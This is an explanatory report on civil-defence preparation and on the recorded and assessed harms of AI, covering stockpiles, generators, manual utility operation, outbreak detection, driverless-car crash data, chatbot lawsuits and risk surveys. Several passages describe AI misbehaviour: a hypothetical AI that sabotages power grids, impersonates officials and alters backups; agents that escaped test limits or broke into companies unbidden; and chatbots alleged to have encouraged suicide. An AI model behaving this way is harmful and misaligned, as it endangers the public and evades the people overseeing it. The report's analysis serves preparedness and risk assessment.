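Civil defence mostly prepares people for the effects of an emergency, such as a loss of power, water or card payments, an epidemic, or false information. Bottled water is equally useful whether a storm, a saboteur or an AI agent has stopped the pumps. Westminster Brief's *Emergency preparedness* records the British minister Dan Jarvis telling MPs that official advice helps "regardless of the cause of the emergency". This matters because investigators may need days to find out whether an AI is involved.

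A blackout in Berlin tested many of these preparations, though it had nothing to do with AI. On 3 January 2026 arsonists set fire to a cable bridge in the south-west of the city. OSW's *Consequences of the Berlin blackout* (2026), an analysis by a Polish research centre, reports that about 100,000 people and 74 care homes lost power. It was Berlin's longest power cut since 1945. Stromnetz Berlin's *Following the arson attack in Lichterfelde* (2026), an update from the grid operator, reports that 36 large emergency generators came into use and other German states sent help.

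Berlin could rely on that help because the rest of Germany still had power. If an AI system blacked out ten cities at once, those cities would have to share the generators. The system could also send residents convincing false warnings in each mayor's voice. It might have altered the engineers' backup files, or the engineers might no longer be able to trust the AI tools they normally used for repairs.

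### What governments ask households to store

In March 2025 the European Commission urged member states to ensure that people could manage for at least 72 hours without essential supplies, Euronews (2025) reported, but countries set their own periods. The Swedish advice in the table comes from three publications by the Swedish Civil Defence and Resilience Agency: *Basics of home preparedness*, *Access to water during a crisis* and the leaflet *Sju dagar* (2026). The British advice comes from the government's Be Ready campaign, as described in IBTimes UK's *UK Government Emergency Preparedness Guidance Urges Supplies for Disruptions Including Cyberattacks* (2026).

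| | Sweden | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Time to manage alone | At least a week | Three days |
| Water | 3 to 5 litres per adult a day, including cooking and basic hygiene | 3 litres per person a day for drinking, plus extra for cooking and washing |
| Food | Keeps without a fridge and needs little or no cooking | Needs no fridge and no cooking |
| Heat | Warm clothes, blankets, sleeping bags and a heater that works without mains power | Warm clothes, blankets and sleeping bags |
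| Cash | 1,000 kronor per adult for a week, if possible | Some notes and coins |
| Radio | Battery, solar or wind-up | Battery or wind-up |

The Swedish agency explains that a week gives society time to gather its resources, though it cannot say exactly what would happen afterwards. It adds that people who can look after themselves leave more help for those who cannot.

Many British households would struggle to meet even the shorter target. The Cabinet Office's *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness 2026* (2026) asked 10,791 adults how long they could cope without power, gas and water. A quarter said one day or less, 41% said two to three days and only 12% said six days or more. These are people's own guesses, and the survey ended five months before the campaign began. Most respondents (82%) thought the government should have full or a large amount of responsibility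 for preparing for local emergencies, while 31% thought they themselves should.

The British government launched its stockpiling campaign quietly, while many people still remembered the empty supermarket shelves of early 2020, according to The National's *UK government advises stockpiling water and food* (2026). The government advises people to add a few items to each normal shopping trip. Households can store water at no extra cost by filling clean bottles from the tap.

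### A household and a hospital after 3 and 14 days

Suppose a retired couple live in a flat, and one of them depends on an oxygen concentrator, an electric machine that extracts oxygen from the air. The power and water fail in January. A nearby hospital has 300 patients and enough diesel to run its generator for 96 hours.

The table shows what each would need. The figure for the couple's water follows the Swedish range. The hospital's figure assumes 50 litres a day for each inpatient, the middle of the 40 to 60 litres that the World Health Organization (WHO) recommends. It leaves out operations, which need more.

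| | 3 days | 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| Water for the couple | 18 to 30 litres | 84 to 140 litres |
| Water for the hospital | 45,000 litres | 210,000 litres |
| Times the hospital must refill its fuel tank | None | Three |
| Chance that a well-maintained generator keeps running | About 95% | 80% |
| Chance that a poorly maintained generator keeps running | About 26% | Under 1% |

Tinned food, blankets and bottled water would keep most couples safe, though uncomfortable, for three days. LondonLovesBusiness' *‘No internet, no card payments and no power’* reports government advice that, without power, a fridge would stay cold for about four hours and a full freezer for up to 48.

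A home oxygen machine would be a problem on the first day of a power cut. A typical model uses about 300 watts, so a portable battery that stores one kilowatt-hour would run it for little more than three hours. A cylinder holding 2,000 litres of oxygen would last less than 17 hours at two litres a minute. During Berlin's 104-hour outage, the fire service answered 40 calls about patients who depended on oxygen equipment, and a quarter of the calls required an emergency doctor, according to osna.fm's *Berlin Blackout*. British households can join a free register that utilities use to identify people who may need extra help, but someone would still have to reach those people.

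After two weeks, even a couple who had followed the Swedish advice would have run out of supplies days earlier. They would depend on water tankers, food deliveries and perhaps a heated shelter. They would also have to collect and dispose of their own waste, because continuing to use a toilet without water can quickly block the sewers. Running a generator or burning fuel indoors could kill them, as it killed people in Texas in 2021.

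The hospital's generator figures come from *Emergency Diesel Generator Backup Power Systems for Military Bases*, published by NREL, a US government energy laboratory. It found that a well-maintained generator has an 80% chance of running for two weeks, while a poorly maintained one has an 80% chance of running for 12 hours. The other figures in the table assume that the risk of failure stays constant. Hospital generators may perform differently from those on military bases, but maintenance probably matters for them too.

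If generators failed independently, adding a second would raise the chance that at least one ran for two weeks from 80% to 96% (1 − 0.2 × 0.2). Their failures often would not be independent, because contaminated fuel or a flood could stop both. Connecting the generators of several buildings in a small local grid works better. *Impact of Emergency Diesel Generator Reliability on Microgrids and Building-Tied Systems* estimates that such a grid has at least a 93% chance of powering every building for two weeks, compared with at most 20% for separate generators. However, the network that connects them gives an intruder another target.

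Backup generators could run out of fuel before they broke down. The Joint Commission's *Emergency Generator* explains that US hospitals must plan for 96 hours without outside support but need not store 96 hours of fuel, and may rely on contracts with suppliers instead. In a wide blackout, every hospital, waterworks and telephone company in the region would call the same suppliers. Even in Berlin, where several large hospitals were back on the grid within about a day, the city asked the army to help transport generator fuel, according to the online encyclopedia article *2026 arson attack on the Berlin power grid*.

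A hospital that cannot stay open can evacuate its patients only if they have somewhere to go. If neighbouring hospitals have also lost power, staff may have to stop routine treatment and reserve electricity for ventilators and operating theatres.

### Running essential services by hand

Utilities can keep some services going by disconnecting their machinery from outside networks. In *CI Fortify* (2025), the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber intelligence agency, asks operators to be able to operate this way for three months and to rebuild vital systems quickly. The agency named advanced AI as one reason for the advice when it published more detailed guidance in July 2026.

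In that guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and its foreign partners describe how a fictional electricity company might isolate itself in stages:

1. Stop staff from controlling the machinery from home.
2. Stop remote control from other computers on the company's premises.
3. Cut every connection between the office and industrial networks.
4. Cut the less important connections to other industrial networks.
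5. Isolate the vital industrial systems completely.

The company would decide in advance what triggers each stage and keep a copy of the plan on paper. It should test the isolation of all its vital systems together, because testing only one may miss a dependency. For example, a controller that seems independent might get the time from an office computer.

Once isolated, the machinery can no longer exchange data automatically with other utilities, so staff have to pass on readings by radio or dedicated telephone line. They need printed diagrams, valves they can turn by hand and spare controllers kept off the infected network. To keep one person at each of 20 pumping stations day and night, a water company would also need 84 people working 40 hours a week (20 × 168 ÷ 40). A company that normally runs those stations from one control room may not employ that many operators.

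Isolation also has risks, because disconnected systems miss security updates and staff may bring in malicious software on memory sticks. Isolation may also come too late. The American version of the guidance assumes that intruders may already be inside the industrial network and that telephones and the internet may be unreliable, according to Crowell & Moring's *CISA’s “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*. The guidance recommends that operators rehearse manual operation but does not legally require it.

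Recovering from a cyberattack is hard without a plan, as Ireland's health service learned in 2021. That May, criminals locked its computers with ransomware, and hospitals went back to pen and paper. The criminals handed over a decryption key within a week, which an AI system trying to cause harm would be unlikely to do, but staff still needed until 21 September to unlock every server. An independent review by the consultancy PwC found that the service had no documented plan for recovering from such a large attack.

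In 2019, ransomware disabled the network of the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro. Some plants kept producing with manual controls and printed orders, and retired employees came back to help. Companies lose this ability as the people who remember the older methods die or move away.

Few exercises include attacks that continue during the repair. The US military research agency DARPA held one that did on Plum Island, New York, in November 2018. Engineers had to restart a small, isolated power grid from a complete blackout while another team attacked it, and they could not trust the readings on their screens. A national grid has far more equipment to check, and much of it is hundreds of kilometres from the nearest expert.

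### Defences after someone releases a pathogen

If checks on DNA orders fail and someone releases a contagious pathogen, the first sign may be a few patients with unusual symptoms, which doctors can notice only after the disease has developed. The first known COVID-19 patients fell ill in early December 2019, but doctors in Wuhan did not raise the alarm until the last days of the month.

Sewage testing can detect infections early because people shed some pathogens before they see a doctor, or without ever feeling ill. Jordan Peccia and colleagues measured the COVID-19 virus in sewage sludge in New Haven, Connecticut, in spring 2020. The sludge showed changes in infections one to four days before hospital admissions did, and six to eight days before official test reports. Much of the lead over test reports came from slow reporting of results. In 2022, British scientists found poliovirus in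 London's sewage, although no one there had developed paralysis, so health officials offered children extra vaccine doses.

Even a few days matter when a disease spreads quickly. If infections doubled every five days, a response that started a week earlier would begin with about 2.6 times fewer people infected (2^(7/5)). But most sewage tests look for known pathogens. Laboratories can sequence all the genetic material in a sample to look for a new one, but this costs more and may miss a pathogen while it is still rare.

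Masks can help against an airborne pathogen before anyone has identified it. In a trial in 600 Bangladeshi villages, Jason Abaluck and colleagues gave out free masks and encouraged people to wear them. Mask use rose from 13% to 42%, and confirmed COVID-19 cases with symptoms fell by about 9%. The effect was modest, but most people still went without a mask, and the masks were mainly cloth or surgical. A well-fitting respirator filters much more of the air, so hospitals and utilities need to stock them for their workers before an outbreak begins.

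Filters can clean the air in a whole room, whether or not the people in it cooperate. At Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge, researchers found the COVID-19 virus in a ward's air on all five days they tested before switching on air filters, and on none of the five days they tested with the filters running. They did not measure whether fewer people caught the disease. Filters take months to install across a city's schools and offices. They also need electricity, so a blackout could make an epidemic worse.

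Isolating patients can end an outbreak if people become infectious only after they feel ill. This was mostly true of SARS, which health workers contained in 2003 after about 8,100 cases, but not of COVID-19. An attacker could choose a pathogen that spreads before symptoms appear, and doctors would then have to isolate people who felt well.

Vaccines can provide the most lasting protection, but they take longest. Chinese scientists published the COVID-19 virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and Britain gave the first authorised dose of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine 332 days later. An international coalition of governments and companies wants to shorten development to 100 days. Infections that doubled every five days could in theory double 20 times in that period, a millionfold increase. Masks, clean air and isolation would therefore have to slow the disease until vaccines were ready.

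### Which warnings to believe

People need accurate instructions in an emergency, and an AI system could imitate the officials who give them. In September 2025 the British government tested its Emergency Alerts system, which sends a message to every compatible phone in an area. By spring 2026, 74% of adults in the Cabinet Office survey knew about the system. The alerts are harder to fake than ordinary text messages, but they depend on phone masts, many of which have at most a few hours of backup power.

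Radio is a good second channel because a wind-up set can receive broadcasts without the internet. LondonLovesBusiness reports that British officials have prepared scripts for a national blackout, which the BBC would broadcast from a secure studio with three days' supplies of food, fuel and water. In Berlin, by contrast, some residents complained that nobody had properly told them where to go for help, according to the German broadcaster DW.

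Official channels can also carry false warnings. In January 2018 an employee mistakenly sent an alert about an incoming missile to phones in Hawaii, and officials took 38 minutes to send a correction to those phones. In 2013 hackers used a Montana television station's emergency system to announce that the dead were rising from their graves. A false report of poisoned tap water would be harder to dismiss.

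Governments can prepare people for some lies. Sweden's 2018 civil defence brochure told every household that any message to stop resisting an invader would be false, as The Week's *What’s inside Sweden’s ‘prepare for war’ survival manual?* reports. This works only for instructions that the government will never give, so it does not work for evacuation orders, which may be genuine.

When people cannot check a warning at once, they can compare the harm from obeying a false one with the harm from ignoring a true one. Going indoors after an alert about toxic smoke does little harm if the alert is false, so it makes sense to go in first and turn on the radio afterwards. An order to leave home on an icy night, or to let a stranger disable a safety device, is worth checking by calling a known telephone number unless there is visible danger.

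### What civilians should not attempt

People who encounter a dangerous robot or drone should move away, put a wall or a locked door between themselves and the machine, and call the police. They should not try to catch it or knock it down. A crashed drone may still carry explosives, and moving it could destroy evidence of who sent it.

Cutting cables or setting fire to a data centre would be worse. RTÉ (2026) reported that the group that claimed responsibility for the Berlin fire said it had wanted to harm the fossil fuel industry, not cause power cuts. The fire still disrupted trains and internet access and affected some hospitals' power supply. Someone who cut a cable to stop a rogue AI could not know whether the cable carried the AI's traffic, an ambulance dispatcher's calls or the order to shut the AI down. People with computer skills can help more by disconnecting their own infected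 devices and giving any records to investigators.

### Whether general resilience is the best investment

The case for resilience is that governments do not know whether an AI system will ever attack, or how. Money spent defending against one imagined attack may be wasted, whereas generators, clean air and trained operators also help in storms and ordinary epidemics. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favour resilience for similar reasons.

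Sceptics can reply that an intelligent attacker, unlike a storm, could study the defences and strike again. It could read the official advice and make an outage last longer than three days, wait until hospitals had used up their fuel, or disable equipment again as soon as engineers had repaired it. In LondonLovesBusiness' *'Remember, it can always get worse'*, a resident of Dnipro, Ukraine, describes weeks of Russian attacks on the city's energy systems and on the crews who repair them. He has solar panels, batteries and a diesel generator, far more than most households could afford.

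The outcome depends on whether people can repair damage faster than the attacker can cause it. If engineers restored ten substations a week while the attacker disabled eight, the blackout would shrink. If the attacker disabled twelve, two more would be out of service every week. Repairs and larger stocks of food and fuel would then only delay the collapse, but the delay would give people time to find and shut down the system responsible.

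Some preparations remain useful even against an attacker that adapts. Bottled water, hand-operated pumps and the care home's mixing valve work whatever an intruder does to the computers. Governments could prioritise such equipment, starting with hospitals, care homes and people who depend on medical devices, since they have the least time to wait for repairs.

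## Recorded harm and official risk assessments

A government choosing between generators, air filters and drone defences needs to know roughly which dangers are most likely. Past injuries are one guide, but AI's role in them ranges from steering a car to answering a question that a search engine could also have answered. The evidence is strongest where investigators can compare what happened with what would probably have happened without AI.

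### Driverless cars

Driverless taxis provide the best evidence, because software makes the driving decisions and American companies must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, counts 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025 in which an automated driving system was on during the 30 seconds before the crash. Espeland makes no claim about safety, and someone else clearly caused many of the crashes. The other vehicle struck the automated one in 94% of sideswipes between vehicles going the same way and in 95% of reversing crashes.

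A crash count says little without the distance driven. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, a 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, or IIHS, compared Waymo's record from 2021 to 2024 with that of human drivers in the same places. Waymo's cars had 64 driverless crashes serious enough for a person to report to the police, in about 50 million miles:

64 ÷ 50 = 1.28 crashes per million miles

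That rate was 68% lower than the human rate, and the rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. The advantage ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, except in Austin, where Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers on a small sample. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish their mileage.

Waymo has since published figures for 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Its cars were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. Over the full distance, that is about 180 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020. For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, the rates were 0.01 for Waymo and 0.21 for human drivers. The company has an interest in the result, but other researchers can check it against the public crash reports. The comparison excludes motorways and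 snowy cities, and the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare its death rate with that of human drivers. The US average is about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, or roughly three over the distance Waymo has driven, so one or two deaths more or fewer would greatly change the comparison.

Individual crashes are harder to interpret than rates. In August 2026, Dallas police said a car had hit a man, causing him to hit a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). His death involved a driverless car, but by this account another car hit him first. NHTSA (2026) is investigating a Waymo that struck and injured a child near a school in January. Waymo said its car had braked to under 6 miles an hour and that, in its own computer model, an attentive human driver would have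 hit the child at about 14.

Software clearly made a pedestrian's injuries worse in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit her and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her and stopped. Most human drivers would have stayed there, but the taxi's software misclassified the collision and pulled over, dragging her about six metres.

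Faults can also persist after a repair. Regulators are asking whether Waymo's software update to keep its cars from passing stopped school buses worked, because reports of violations continued, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026).

Responsibility for a crash is more open to dispute when the car has a driver-assistance system, because a person must still watch the road and take over when needed. US crash investigators concluded in March 2026 that drivers' overreliance on Ford's hands-free system had contributed to two fatal crashes, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026). An attentive driver might have avoided them. Federal records listed Tesla's system as in use in three other fatal crashes, according to Hill and Parkinson's *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (2026).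 The reporting rule covers any system that was on within 30 seconds of impact, so the driver may have taken over before the crash.

Tesla accounts for about 85% of the industry's crash reports on such systems, covering nearly 4,000 crashes, according to Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site. But Electrek also believes that Tesla's cars drive the most miles with these systems on, so Tesla's share of the reports doesn't show that its cars are the most dangerous.

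### Industrial robots and military targeting

Factory robots killed workers long before modern AI. Larry Layne found 41 robot-related deaths in US workplace records from 1992 to 2017, fewer than two a year. In 78% of them, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, often during maintenance. Most factory robots repeat fixed movements, so these deaths show the risks of heavy machinery more than those of AI. In most cases, a fence or a locked power switch would have done more to protect the worker than better software. A death in South Korea in November 2023 is closer to an AI failure, since the robot reportedly mistook a man for a box of vegetables and crushed him.

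Military targeting may account for far more deaths, but outsiders can't say how many. In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said they sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a target. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

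If the officers are right, AI's main contribution was speed. Israel would have bombed Gaza without it, but human analysts could hardly have produced so many names so quickly. Investigators would need the target files and the reason for each strike to work out how many people died because of the software. AI's role is also hard to establish in the case of the note about a school in Iran that the US military missed, because hurried analysts without AI might have missed it too.

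### Attackers who consulted chatbots

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army special forces soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before it exploded. Fortune (2025) reported seven minor injuries and almost no damage to the hotel, partly because the steel-sided truck absorbed much of the blast. Livelsberger had asked ChatGPT about buying and using explosive materials the day before he rented the truck, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal. MPR News (2025) reported that the local sheriff said he knew of no earlier US case in which ChatGPT had helped someone build such a device.

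ChatGPT probably saved Livelsberger some time. OpenAI said ChatGPT's answers contained information already available online and included warnings against illegal activity. Livelsberger also had years of military training, so he could probably have planned and carried out a similar attack using a search engine instead.

Guy Bartkus bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May 2025, killing himself and injuring four people, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). The Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* says records from an AI chat application show that Bartkus had researched powerful explosions in January. It also alleges that another man, Daniel Park, supplied large amounts of the main chemical and stayed with Bartkus for two weeks, during which they ran experiments. Park died in custody in June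 2025, so the allegations against him never went to trial.

The chemicals and the accomplice look more important here than the chatbot. Bartkus had almost four months after the recorded research to read and experiment. But neither case proves that AI made no difference. Nobody can rerun either attack without it, and a convenient answer may keep a hesitant person from giving up.

### Self-harm and violence alleged in lawsuits

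Several families have sued AI companies over deaths that followed long conversations with chatbots. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. In 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in them and encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Later that year OpenAI was also sued by the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son had killed her and then himself. The estate alleges that ChatGPT strengthened his delusion that she was plotting against him.

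OpenAI denied causing Raine's death, saying that he had been at risk for years and that ChatGPT had repeatedly told him to seek help. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and several others, but a settlement does not establish the cause of a death.

Records of what a chatbot wrote are better evidence than exists for most influences on a suicidal person, but they cannot show what the person would have done without the chatbot. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of them would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect. Others may be alive because a chatbot persuaded them to call for help, and those cases do not appear in lawsuits. To estimate the overall effect, researchers would need to compare similar people with and without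 access to chatbots.

### Whether an AI has killed against its operators' wishes

None of these crash records, police statements, workplace studies or military reports describes a death that an AI system caused while resisting or evading the people in charge of it. The published accounts of the 2026 network break-ins by AI agents describe stolen login details and malicious code, but no injuries. Most of this evidence comes from the United States, and some comes from companies' own reports about themselves. It does not come from a systematic search of AI incident databases or of records in languages other than English, so a case may have been missed.

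The answer also depends on what "against its operators' wishes" means. Uber did not want its car to kill a pedestrian in 2018, but nobody was trying to stop the car when it failed to brake, so that death is better described as an accident. The cases in the lawsuits fit the phrase better if the families are right that models that developers had trained to direct suicidal users to help did the opposite in long conversations. Such behavior could meet the broad European definition of loss of control, which includes losing the ability to reliably direct a model, but it is very different from an AI escaping and attacking people.

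### What incident databases miss and count twice

The AI Incident Database relies mainly on news reports that people submit and editors review. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56% more than in 2023. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in news articles. Both the database and the monitor include many events without physical harm, such as faked videos and wrongful arrests.

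Records of AI harm miss cases that no journalist reports or that nobody connects to AI, as could easily happen with a scald in a care home. Military secrecy hides other cases. Electrek found that local news had covered some fatal Tesla crashes as ordinary accidents, while the federal reports that mentioned driver assistance had key details blacked out.

Double counting inflates totals. The Dallas death could produce a company report, a police report, dozens of articles and an entry in each database. IIHS removed hundreds of redundant records from federal crash data. It found that only 22% of the 736 remaining crashes on public roads with automation engaged were serious enough for a person to report. A rising total can also reflect wider use of AI or more press attention. Without a measure of use, such as miles driven, a database can show that a kind of harm happens but not how often to expect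 it.

### How official assessments treat AI

Official assessments consider possible future harm as well as past injuries. The US Department of Homeland Security commissioned RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) after Congress required a study of threats to civilisation. The table compares it with the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and the 2025 edition of Britain's National Risk Register.

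| | International AI Safety Report 2026 | RAND, 2024 | UK National Risk Register, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it compares | Risks from general-purpose AI | AI and five other global hazards | 89 acute risks to Britain |
| Period | Mainly the present, with a look towards 2030 | Direction of risk over the next decade | Two years for malicious risks, five for others |
| Ranking | None; groups risks into misuse, malfunctions and wider effects on society | No single ranking | Scores for likelihood and impact |
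| Result for AI | Current systems cannot yet cause the most serious loss of control, but relevant abilities are improving | Could worsen nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, or leave people disempowered | No separate score for rogue AI; a separate analysis treats AI as a long-term risk |
| Confidence | Experts disagree widely about loss of control | Likelihood "deeply uncertain", with little evidence | Does not apply to rogue AI |

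Willis and colleagues could give useful numbers for some natural hazards because geologists and astronomers have long records. They put the annual chance of a supervolcanic eruption at 0.0067%, or about 0.7% over a century. A large asteroid hits about once in 10 million years, a chance of about 0.001% per century. They found published estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century ranging from negligible to more than 80%.

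The assessment gave no number for AI and no confident estimate of how much the risk would change over the decade. It suggested developing safer systems, keeping people in charge of dangerous decisions and being able to withdraw a faulty system. It listed nothing for AI under response and recovery because the possible paths and outcomes were too uncertain. That seems too pessimistic, since much of civil defence works whatever the cause of the disaster.

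The British register is more useful for short-term planning. It gives a pandemic a 5% to 25% chance over five years and the highest impact score, "catastrophic". But that score starts at about 1,000 deaths in Britain, while RAND considered threats to humanity as a whole, so the two documents use the word for different scales of harm. An AI-assisted cyberattack or epidemic would appear under cyberattacks or disease, so AI's absence from the scores does not mean officials consider it harmless.

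### What experts say when asked for a probability

Surveys provide numerical estimates of the risk of extinction from AI. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals, about 15% of those it contacted. It gave different groups different versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

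In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, about the risks of human extinction and catastrophe. It defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors and catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
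|---|---|---|
| About 1,300 AI researchers | Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 5% |
| About 660 AI researchers | "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causes it | 10% |
| About 660 AI researchers | Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% |
| AI experts in the tournament | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
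| AI experts in the tournament | AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters | AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% |

The researchers' answers are inconsistent as a group. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways together. Yet the group asked the narrower question gave a median estimate twice as high. The narrower wording probably reminded people of a specific danger. The answers also provide little information about deaths, since "disempowerment" includes futures in which everyone survives.

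Waymo's injury rate is a count of crashes divided by miles driven, and another 100 million miles will show whether it holds. The 5% chance of extinction is the median of survey answers, which reflect how likely respondents believe extinction is after weighing arguments. Those who answered may be more or less worried than those who did not. More respondents would make the median more precise but no closer to the true risk. The surveys do show that many people who build AI take the danger seriously, and that skilled forecasters who debated them still considered it much less likely.

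### The main scenarios compared

The table combines this record with the evidence on each route to harm. A missing step is one that nobody has publicly demonstrated, though it may still be possible.

| Scenario | Evidence so far | Steps still missing | Possible scale | Who considers it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes involving automated cars | Recorded injuries and deaths | None | Individual deaths | Already happening, though Waymo's injury rate is below the human average |
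| Bombings or shootings with chatbot help | Two bombings in 2025 | Proof that AI made an attack possible or deadlier | Individual deaths to mass casualties | Police already treat it as a real threat |
| Military action based on an AI error | The reported near-boarding of a Chinese ship; disputed accounts of targeting | Proof that AI caused particular deaths; escalation between major powers | Individual deaths to war | Officials have warned of weak checks |
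| AI-assisted attack on power or water | Intrusions, and successful attacks on simulated networks | Lasting physical damage at many sites | Mass casualties | The head of Britain's NCSC expects AI-assisted attacks on old equipment by 2028 |
| Hijacking a fleet of cars or robots | Researchers have taken over individual machines | A malicious update that overrides drivers and safety limits | Mass casualties | No clear expert consensus |
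| Biological attack with AI help | Strong computer tests, but no clear gain for novices in a 2025 laboratory trial | Materials, production, testing and release | Mass casualties or worse | Amodei fears it; sceptics doubt that information is the main obstacle |
| Rogue AI defeats states | Agents have escaped test limits and broken into companies | Lasting hostile goals, cooperation, and control of weapons or governments | Defeat of states | Kokotajlo takes it seriously; Narayanan and Kapoor expect time to respond |
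| AI causes extinction | Arguments and scenarios only | Everything needed for defeat, plus killing isolated survivors and, if the AI is to outlast people, self-sufficiency | Extinction | Yudkowsky and Soares, if anyone builds AI far more intelligent than people; RAND could not rule it out |

Further down the table, the possible harm generally grows and the evidence gets weaker. A planner would spend the whole budget on road safety if they looked only at recorded injuries, or on preventing extinction if they looked only at the worst possible outcome.

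### Two ways to misread the record

Dismissing a danger because it has never killed anyone is a mistake. Capable AI agents have been in wide use for only about two years. Even if out-of-control agents caused one deadly incident a year on average, there would be about a 14% chance of seeing none in two years (e^−2). The systems also change quickly, so a safe record with last year's models may not apply to this year's. Before July 2026, there was no well-known case of AI agents breaking into an outside company without being instructed to. By the end of that month, OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed at least one.

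The opposite mistake is to treat a vivid scenario as a forecast. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then break off relations. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high, although the two events together cannot be more likely than the break alone. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, which made it easier to believe. *AI 2027* gives reasons for dozens of events in a row, so readers may find the whole sequence more convincing than they should find any single prediction in it.

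Even if nobody can say how likely a scenario is, it can help governments find gaps in their plans, as RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise did.
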